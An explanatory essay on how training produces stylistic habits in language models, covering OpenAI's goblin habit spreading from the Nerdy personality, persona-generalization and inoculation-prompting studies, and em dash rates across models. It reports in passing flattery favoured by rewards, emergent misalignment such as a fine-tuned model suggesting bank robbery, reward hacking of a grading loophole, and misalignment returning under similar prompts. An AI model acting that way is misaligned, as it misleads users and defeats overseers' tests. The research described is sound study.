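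Flattery is hard to address with either approach because it affects both the tone and substance of an answer. In 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed a change in tone, while users were getting worse advice. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery, but it didn't prevent this because the rewards favoured flattery and no launch test measured it. Broad values also need support from rewards and tests, which are harder to design for values than for rules.

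In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asks GPT to consider how users might respond if they had relevant information or more time to think. It also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. A thumbs-up records only immediate approval, so training for users' considered responses requires another source of ratings. OpenAI says that it is exploring new training methods and that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

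## Goblins in GPT-5 and a reward that escaped its setting

A company that offers several personalities needs to be able to train one without changing the others. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that it had failed to do this with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant only for Nerdy had favoured metaphors about goblins, and mentions of goblins also became more common in answers to people who had never selected that personality.

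### Tracing the word

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025, so the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and the team did not find these increases especially alarming.

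Mentions of goblins rose more sharply with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI checked where they appeared. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. Nerdy's system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to use playful language. That partly explained the habit, although the parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention goblins.

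The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search the reinforcement learning data and compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with these words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI does not explain why. Perhaps a creature metaphor is an easy sign of playfulness for a grader to detect.

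OpenAI did not publish the size of this advantage either, but it could have been small. By the same arithmetic as for raters' slight preferences, at $\beta = 0.05$ a rare word becomes 175% more common if answers containing it win 51.3% of comparisons. This is only a rough guide, since OpenAI's $\beta$ is unknown and the 175% figure is for all of ChatGPT. But a person reading a few pairs of answers would probably not notice a preference this slight.

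### How the habit left its prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit had spread beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions of the creatures during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

The ideal solution to the training objective would not spread goblins beyond Nerdy, because each combination of system prompt and question has its own tilted distribution. If the reward for an ordinary prompt does not depend on goblins, the best solution for that prompt leaves their rate unchanged, however strongly another reward favours them under Nerdy.

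A real model cannot adjust its answers to each prompt separately, because the same weights produce all of them. Suppose that training under the Nerdy prompt adds $\delta$ to the score the model gives "goblin" before turning scores into probabilities, and that the same addition takes effect under every other prompt. For a rare word with probability $p$, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}} \approx p\,e^{\delta}.$$

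Both rates then rise by about the same factor, as OpenAI observed. If goblins appeared in one Nerdy answer in 100 and one ordinary answer in 7,800, tripling both rates would bring them to about one in 34 and one in 2,600. Nerdy's share of all mentions would stay at about two thirds. So the concentration of goblins in Nerdy answers is compatible with the habit spreading to all other answers.

Mentions of creatures rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is OpenAI's best evidence that the habit spread from one prompt to another through shared weights. However, mentions would rise in the same way if another reward, applied to all prompts, also slightly favoured creature words. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, but it reports no such run. It also gives only relative increases, so outsiders cannot tell whether an ordinary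 user would have seen a goblin mentioned once a week or once a year.

### When answers become training examples

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a particular tic. The tic then appears more often in the answers the model produces during training. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the tic from them.

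SFT by itself reproduces a habit at the rate found in its examples, so reward or selection has to raise that rate first. But SFT can move a habit from one setting to another if the examples lose their original system prompts. Suppose a developer collected answers in the same mix as ChatGPT's traffic, with 2.5% from Nerdy, and removed the system prompts. Based on OpenAI's percentages, goblins would be about 2.9 times as common in this collection as in non-Nerdy answers. A model that matched the collection would mention goblins at that higher rate with all users. Whether OpenAI removed the prompts is unknown.

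The team searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found that the model overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

These findings fit the loop but do not show how much it contributed. OpenAI does not say how many examples contained the words or how many of those a model had written. GPT-5.5 had also started training before the company found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have affected it directly. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by training one copy without the creature examples and another without the reward, but it reports neither experiment.

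### The repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words.

Retiring the personality quickly reduced goblin mentions because it removed the prompt that produced most of them. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds with no change to the weights. OpenAI's chart shows such a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the company attributes it to the retirement. Removing the reward prevents further amplification, but a habit can persist after training stops rewarding it, as "Certainly!" did in the earlier example. Filtering the training examples keeps the next model from copying the word.

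A filter that looks for words may discard good answers about folklore or pigeons, and it may miss traces of the habit that don't involve the word. Willison's *Subliminal Learning* describes an extreme case of the second problem. Researchers used a model with a preference for owls to generate lists of numbers, then trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists. When asked for their favourite animal, the original GPT-4.1 answered "Dolphin" and the trained copy answered "Owl". Nobody has shown that the goblin habit spread this way, but the experiment is a reason to measure the next model's answers as well as search its training data.

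These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added a line to the developer prompt, the system prompt that Codex places before each conversation. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the line appeared twice in the prompt and became public when OpenAI posted a document on GitHub. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives the full wording, under which the model must not mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the line.

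Restoring older weights, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o a year earlier, would have meant giving up the new model. The instruction was much easier to add, but it left the habit in the weights and had to counteract it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured a similar conflict in a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained it to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt that told it to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100% to 26.2%, while the model without this training accepted none. An instruction against goblins may work better or worse than this, and OpenAI published no count of goblins in Codex with and without it.

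### Goblins in small models

Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the goblin habit. They prompted Qwen3-4B with the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin, then had it answer thousands of varied requests. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it mentioned "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on these answers, pairing the answers with a different system prompt for each copy, and then counted mentions of goblins under the prompt used in training and under others.

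How far the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, and Llama in 60.1% and 50.5%. When the training prompt described a more distinctive role, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. After training under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others.

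Earlier training could remove this separation. The researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it further under a persona prompt. The table shows the share of answers that mention a goblin, averaged over three persona prompts.

| Training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
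| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% was there before the persona training began, but that training added about 22 points under other prompts. Used on its own, it had left the rate under those prompts at 0.4%. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's answers in every context. In their account, training that changes the default persona spreads widely, while training under a persona remote from it has a more local effect. Across their fine-tuned models, the further a prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state before training, the more the new behaviour was confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

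Different units may explain part of the apparent conflict between the 0.4% and OpenAI's account, in which a habit rewarded only under Nerdy rose everywhere. OpenAI compared relative increases, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared percentage points. If the untrained model mentioned goblins in one answer in 10,000, then 0.4% would be a fortyfold rise, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would notice it. The training methods also differed, since Zhao's team used SFT on examples that all contained a goblin, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning within a much longer process. Earlier training in that process could have made the habit more likely to spread, or SFT on reused answers could have carried it beyond Nerdy.

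To keep the habit from spreading, the researchers also penalized changes outside the training prompt. While the model learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", they added a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's answers when there was no system prompt. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama, while rising slightly under the training prompt. Mixing the original model's answers into the training worked about as well. An ordinary KL penalty covers only the prompts that appear in training, so it does little to prevent changes under other prompts. The new penalty doesn't require a list of unwanted words, so it would have been useful to OpenAI, where nobody expected the model to start mentioning goblins.

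Simply training less is a poorer remedy. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on answers about one subject that showed a trait such as excessive flattery, then measured the trait on other subjects. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is its rate on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ its rate on another, the results fell close to a line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

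where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Changes to the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along this line. They reduced the spread mainly by weakening the trait where the researchers wanted it.

Training only the last three layers of the network reduced the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects, but it did not reduce the spread of flattery. Models trained to flatter people who asked about law flattered those who asked about finance, security or sport about equally often, whichever layers the researchers trained. These experiments varied the subject, not the system prompt, but they suggest that a style may be harder to confine than a type of bad advice.

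### Bird names and other narrow lessons

Narrow training can change a model's general character as well as spread a word like "goblin". Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. In conversations on other subjects, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

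The examples fit a model that uses old names for birds and a model that speaks from the nineteenth century equally well. SFT only trains the model to make the example answers more probable, so it doesn't directly favor the narrower behavior. The broader change may be easier to learn for a model trained on a lot of nineteenth-century writing, because old bird names appear there alongside old opinions and old science.

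Harmful examples can have a similar effect. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked the model for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow subject to unrelated ones.

Harmless training examples can also lead to misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. If a company uses books or dialogues to teach a model an eccentric or old-fashioned voice, the training could also affect the model's facts and values, and a check limited to word choice would miss the change.

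### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Tan and colleagues proposed *inoculation prompting*, a way to train a model on a set of examples so that it learns one trait without learning another. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed the same method in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Both groups add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, leave the example answers unchanged, and remove the instruction when people use the model. If the instruction already makes the model show the trait, the examples contain nothing surprising in that respect, so training should do little to change the model's general behaviour.

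One of Tan's tests measured a model's choice of language, which is as easy to count as a stock phrase. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. On ordinary requests afterwards, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then repeated the training but added "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompts of the Spanish half. Without that instruction, the new model reliably answered in French and never in Spanish, so the Spanish examples had almost no effect on its default language.

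Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Let $T_0$ be the level of a trait in the original model, $T_0(s)$ its level when the prompt contains the instruction $s$, and $T^*$ its level in the training examples. If training with the instruction brings the model to $T^*$ under that instruction, the trait's level without the instruction, $T_1$, is given by

$$T_1 - T_0 = k\,\big(T^* - T_0(s)\big),$$

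where $k$ is the fraction of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 for brevity, the examples score 80, and the instruction "Write a brief response" already brings the model to 75. With $k = 1$, training raises ordinary answers from 30 to 35. Training without the instruction would have raised them to 80.

The researchers tried this method with GPT-4.1 mini on examples that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. The method worked less well on examples that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness kept the model from becoming either more playful or more empathetic, probably because playful answers also tend to sound empathetic. So the method separates two features of style only if asking for one does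 not also produce the other.

In 32 comparisons covering eight traits, $k$ was consistently close to 1. This means that almost everything the model learned under an instruction also appeared without it, as the goblins did without the Nerdy prompt. In Zhao's goblin experiments with persona prompts, the same fraction would be below 0.01. The prompts may explain the difference, since "Write a brief response" doesn't change the assistant's character, while a persona prompt replaces it. The measurements also differed, because the traits were graded from 0 to 100, whereas Zhao counted answers that contained one rare word.

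### Why the Nerdy prompt did not contain the goblins

OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality under a prompt that explicitly asked for playfulness, and a playful habit spread anyway. This apparent failure of inoculation is consistent with Wichers and colleagues' formula, under which a prompt can protect only against traits it already produces. The Nerdy prompt presumably made answers playful before the reward took effect, so the model had little left to learn about playfulness in general. But the prompt would have produced few goblins compared with the rate the reward favoured. For goblins, the difference $T^* - T_0(s)$ was therefore still large, and with $k$ near 1 most of it would reach ordinary conversations.

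Tan and colleagues' results support this reading. They trained models to write insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. Prompts that described the unwanted behaviour prevented most of it, but a very similarly worded prompt that left out the behaviour did not. In Wichers and colleagues' tests on flattery, an instruction to praise the user reduced praise but left the model just as likely to agree with wrong answers. An instruction for playfulness might likewise fail to reduce mentions of goblins.

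OpenAI could test this explanation. If the Nerdy prompt kept the traits it described from spreading, ordinary answers should have mentioned goblins much more often but become only a little more playful overall. OpenAI has published counts only for particular words, which don't measure playfulness. Users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, which might mean that more than the word "goblin" had spread, but OpenAI does not connect that complaint to the Nerdy reward.

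Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a model trained with a fixed prompt can learn to show a trait only when that prompt is present, even if the prompt's content is arbitrary. This effect may explain some of inoculation's success. Varying the prompt's wording across training examples weakens the effect, which helps the wanted trait carry over but also brings back some of the unwanted one. Nerdy had its own system prompt, so the goblins should have stayed with that prompt, as they nearly did in Zhao's small models. They spread anyway, so either the effect is weaker in a large model with a long training history, or something else, such as the reuse of answers as SFT examples, caused the spread.

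Both 2025 papers tested only SFT, whereas the Nerdy reward acted through reinforcement learning, where the case for inoculation is slightly different. If the prompt demands a goblin and every sampled answer contains one, a reward for goblins cannot favour any answer over the others, so it reinforces nothing. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* notes in its review of the field that Anthropic has used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, adds that Anthropic found even general instructions effective when the model was learning from answers it had just generated, while SFT needed specific ones.

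Zhao and colleagues got weaker results when they trained a model on programming problems with a loophole in the grading. Without protection, the model exploited the loophole in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt. Training with a prompt that described the loophole and permitted its use lowered the range to 23% to 45%, but it also removed most of the improvement in real problem-solving. Their penalty for changing the model's default answers reduced exploitation to 0.2% or less and kept the improvement.

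Inoculation can also leave a trait that returns under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when the system prompt resembled the one from training, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but still present when the training answers came from the model itself. If the same holds for style, a model inoculated with "You often mention goblins" might mention them again when a developer writes "You never mention goblins", which is close to what OpenAI put in Codex's prompt.

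To name a trait, a developer also has to know about it before training. OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins after it had released GPT-5.1, and found the reward that caused them only after GPT-5.4.

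## The em dash, from overuse to near absence

By 2024 readers had noticed so many em dashes in ChatGPT's writing that some younger ones called the mark the "ChatGPT hyphen", according to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*. The goblin habit was harder to spot, and OpenAI had to search its models' answers before it understood it. The em dash is also one of the simplest stylistic targets a company could choose, because it is a single character that a program can count without error and a writer can usually replace with a comma, a colon, brackets or a full stop. By September 2026 the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had almost stopped using it.

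### How often models and people use it

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set of essays without further instructions and another with instructions to use flowing prose and no markdown, the plain-text notation that chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. The essays totaled about 240,000 words. For comparison, Freeburg counted the em dashes in eight published essays of criticism, journalism and technical writing, which totaled 57,232 words.

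The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words under each condition, and the number of markdown features (headings, bold passages and lists) when there was no instruction against them.

| Model | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, markdown forbidden | Markdown features, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
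| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 used them more than three times as often as the average human writer in the sample, but less often than the heaviest user. An essay with eleven dashes could easily come from a person. People noticed the model's habit because so many of them use it to write that the same habit appeared in a large amount of text.

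The samples are small. Most models wrote ten essays per condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only three, and the eight human essays are too few to represent human writing. When Freeburg later reran some of the models without instructions, GPT-4.1 went from 10.62 to 11.51 and GPT-5.4 from 1.43 to 0.75. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama is far too large to be explained by this kind of variation, but the order of the models in the middle of the table could easily change in another run.

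### Telling a model to stop

In the second experiment, Freeburg gave four of the models a third set of instructions, which forbade markdown and said "Do not use em dashes."

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

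Even when explicitly told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 wrote more of them than the average human in the sample. In a smaller test with essays of up to 5,000 words, it wrote 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words by default and 6.97 when told to write none. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 12.91 per 1,000 words by default and none when told not to.

A count of zero doesn't prove that a model never uses em dashes when told not to. If each set again came to about 10,000 words, a model with a true rate of 0.3 dashes per 1,000 words would write none about one time in twenty. GPT-4.1 kept about a third of its dashes under the prohibition. If GPT-5.4 had done the same, it would have written two or three in 10,000 words on average, and a count of zero would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Its zero is therefore weak evidence that it follows the rule better than GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 would have written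 about 28, so chance can't plausibly explain its zero.

OpenAI had announced a few months earlier that ChatGPT was better at following this kind of instruction. Users can write standing requests for all their conversations in a ChatGPT setting called custom instructions. They had long struggled to stop the dashes this way, and Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT used to ignore the request. On 14 November 2025, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT now followed it, according to ARY News' *OpenAI finally lets users ban em dashes in ChatGPT custom instructions*. He called this a "small-but-happy win", and the company confirmed the change on Threads, as Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* describes. OpenAI published no rates from before or after the change and did not explain how it had made it.

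The announcement applied only to people who had written the instruction. Everyone else still got the model's default rate, which is separate from its ability to follow the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had one of the highest default rates of em dashes in Freeburg's test but used none when told not to.

A company can train a model to obey requests about em dashes by rewarding obedience on prompts that contain such requests, although the effects of this kind of training can spill over to other prompts, as happened with the goblins. To change the default, the company has to change the rewards or examples for ordinary prompts that don't mention punctuation. It also has to decide how many em dashes the model should use when a user states no preference.

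### Markdown in the training text

The reason models came to use so many em dashes by default is still disputed. Freeburg traces the habit to markdown. Much of the well-organised text on the web comes from sites such as GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit, where people write or used to write in markdown. In markdown, a hyphen starts a list item and a row of hyphens divides sections of a page. A model trained on such text would learn to associate dashes of every kind with breaks between ideas. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and bullets but keeps the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training (Freeburg calls all of it "RLHF" for short) then raises or lowers the rate.

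If Freeburg's account is right, an instruction against markdown should remove the headings and leave most of the em dashes. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit this prediction, with em dash rates falling by 14% and 22%. But the rates for the three Claude models fell by between 84% and 98%, although the instruction didn't mention dashes. Perhaps these models treat the em dash as a kind of formatting. That would still connect it with markdown, but not in the way Freeburg's account predicts.

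Models that use more markdown should also use more em dashes. The two default rates have a correlation of about 0.57 across the twelve models in Freeburg's table, which gives this prediction some support. But the models come from five companies, so they amount to fewer than twelve independent cases, and the same correlation would appear if raters preferred text that looks organised.

The third prediction is that the habit should exist before post-training. Freeburg tested this on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The base version wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, along with 28 markdown features. The Instruct version wrote no em dashes in 9,241 words and used five markdown features. The base model's rate is less than a sixth of the human average, so it underused the mark, although Freeburg takes the four dashes as proof of a latent tendency. And because Meta's post-training lowered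 the rate, the comparison can't show how another company's post-training might have raised it. Testing that would require the base version of a model such as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has not released.

Freeburg admits the explanation is hard to refute, because a high em dash rate counts as amplification by post-training and a low rate as suppression. A better test would use a model trained on books or transcribed speech with almost no markdown. If the explanation is right, that model should have a low rate from the start. Freeburg knew of no such model that would allow a controlled comparison.

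### Older printed books

*Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, a blog post by Goedecke, suggests scanned books as a possible cause. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in late 2022, did not overuse em dashes. GPT-4o used about ten times as many, and GPT-4.1 used even more. Between the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, AI companies began scanning printed books for training text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. The scanned books may have been older than the pirated e-books that companies had used before, which are mostly modern. Goedecke cites a study of English punctuation in which dashes peaked around 1860 at about 0.35% of the word count, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades.

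Older books alone can't explain the rise in em dashes. A rate of 0.35% is 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, so a model that perfectly copied the punctuation of 1860 would use a third as many as GPT-4.1. Adding books with 30% more dashes also couldn't produce a tenfold rise. Some books have higher rates. *Moby-Dick* has 1,728 em dashes by Goedecke's count, or roughly eight per 1,000 words. But a model would have to learn mainly from books like that to approach GPT-4.1's rate, and Goedecke is puzzled that AI prose doesn't otherwise read like Melville.

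If this explanation is right, the em dash rate should rise and fall with the share of old books in the training text. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the companies don't publish what they train on. Goedecke also concedes that the explanation fails if OpenAI was already scanning books before GPT-3.5.

Independent evidence points to a change at about the time Goedecke proposes. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, searched 69,632 medical papers on the preprint server medRxiv for em dashes in the Discussion section, where authors write most freely. Through the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, about 4% of these sections had at least one. The share rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. Sections such as Acknowledgments showed almost no rise, so a change in the server's typesetting is unlikely to explain the increase.

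The delay could mean that models began overusing em dashes after GPT-3.5, or that researchers took a year or two to start writing with chatbots. Czuma cautions that the study can't establish a cause. Even if newer models were responsible, their raters may have changed in the same years as their training data.

### Raters' taste

Only one of the explanations is supported by testimony from inside a company. According to 99% Invisible, Altman said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had added more em dashes because users liked them, and then said, "Now I think we have too many." He didn't say whether the developers had deliberately increased the use of dashes or whether the increase had come from training on users' ratings.

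A very mild preference would have been enough. Suppose that the number of em dashes in a 1,000-word answer follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady rate $\lambda$. Suppose too that each dash adds $w$ to the reward. Multiplying the probability of $n$ dashes by the exponential of the reward, as in the tilted distribution, gives

$$\pi^*(n) \;\propto\; \frac{\lambda^n}{n!}\, e^{wn/\beta} \;=\; \frac{\big(\lambda e^{w/\beta}\big)^n}{n!},$$

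which is another Poisson distribution with its mean multiplied by $e^{w/\beta}$. Going from the human average of 3.23 to GPT-4.1's 10.62 means multiplying by 3.3. At $\beta = 0.05$, this takes a reward of only 0.06 per dash. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with an extra dash would win 51.5% of comparisons.

A direct test would show people pairs of passages that differ only in their dashes, much as Juzek and Ward did with vocabulary. On the numbers above, people should prefer a passage with ten extra dashes about 64% of the time, which a modest experiment could detect. Neither Freeburg nor Goedecke ran such an experiment. The results would also be harder to interpret now, because many readers take the em dash as a sign of AI and may reject it for that reason, as Juzek and Ward's participants seem to have done with "delve".

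Goedecke checked whether the dashes come from the English of raters in Africa. In a collection of Nigerian English, em dashes made up 0.022% of the word count, less than a tenth of the general rate. This probably rules out dialect as the source, though people writing informally may type a hyphen instead because most keyboards have no em dash key.

Raters' taste is the best supported of the three explanations. It can explain the size of the effect, which old books can't, and it fits what Altman said. The evidence is still thin, and the three explanations could all be true, because preference training can only strengthen a habit the model already has, and the model may have learned this one from markdown or old novels. Freeburg reaches much the same view.

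### The default rate falls

OpenAI's default rate had already dropped by the time of Freeburg's test, in which GPT-5.4 wrote 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words, below the human average. In August 2026, The Economist also found that ChatGPT used fewer em dashes than people (quoted in Gruber, 2026). The newspaper gave summaries of its own articles to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, had them write new versions without consulting the web, and compared the results across 1.2 million words. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than the other models. The models also used fewer commas and semicolons than people and hardly any parentheses, so the newspaper suggested that a lack of punctuation had become the better sign of AI writing.

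The most detailed count comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters'*, advises readers to treat the study with caution for that reason. However, Graphite has put the articles and counts online, so anyone can check them.

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) describes a comparison between 10,000 human articles and 90,000 AI articles on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine models. The human articles all predate ChatGPT, so no chatbot could have helped write them. The models worked from summaries of these articles, which keeps the subject matter roughly equal (Сизов, 2026, *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»*). Every model got the same prompt, with no request to sound human or avoid known habits (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*), so the study measures default style.

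GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers and 95% less often than GPT-5, released about a year earlier. GPT-5 had therefore used them at about 2.4 times the human rate. Claude Opus 5 was close to the human rate.

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Graphite repeated the comparison for an October update, *AI Tells* (2026), and found that the rate of em dashes had fallen by 99%. Franzen gives the exact figures as 2.92 per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, or about one em dash every 340 words and one every 67,000.

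A separate count confirms the fall but gives much higher rates. Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, measured em dash use in both models' answers from its chat contests in August and September. *AI 写作特征减少* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.8 for Opus 5.5, a drop of about 95%. Opus 5 therefore used the mark five times as often in conversation as in Graphite's articles, and Opus 5.5 about fifty times as often.

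Opus 5 wrote articles with a normal number of em dashes and chat answers with far too many. A company that checked only the model's articles would have found nothing to correct. The Economist's finding that Claude used more em dashes than human writers seems to conflict with Graphite's finding of a near match, but the two studies compared Claude with different human writers and may have used different versions of it.

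The human rate also varies. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* reports that em dashes rose from 0.58 per 1,000 words in early 2023 to 1.12 in early 2026, with some dips in between, in a sample of 490,000 English-language web pages. Chatbots wrote an unknown share of the later pages. Freeburg's published essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words. A developer who wanted a model to use em dashes as often as people do would have to choose which people, what kind of writing, and which year to match.

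### Near absence as a target

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a target for em dashes, so it is hard to judge how well they did. If Anthropic wanted articles to have as many em dashes as people use, Opus 5 already met that target and Opus 5.5 missed it by a factor of nearly 200. If it wanted em dashes to nearly disappear because readers now take them as a sign of AI, Opus 5.5 is close to perfect. Both companies have shown that they can change the rate a lot, but not that they can set it at a chosen value and keep it there.

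The Poisson formula suggests that overshooting is easy because the dash rate depends exponentially on the penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, a penalty of 0.26 per dash would cut a model's rate from 2.92 to 0.015. Half that penalty would still cut it to 0.21, a fourteenth of the original rate. A developer who sets a fixed penalty slightly too high can therefore remove most of the dashes that were supposed to stay.

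The models' use of the em dash moved closer to that of human writers, but the rest of their prose did not consistently do the same. Graphite's researchers looked for "tells", which are words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers, subject to minimum frequencies. They also measured how far each model's word frequencies diverged from those in the human articles. For a third measure, "mannered prose", Claude Opus 5 graded 1,000 articles per model for metaphor and flourish used in place of direct statement. Human writers scored 6.65.

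| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 2.92 per 1,000 words | 0.015 per 1,000 words | 88% below the human rate |
| Tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
| Divergence from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Mannered prose | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

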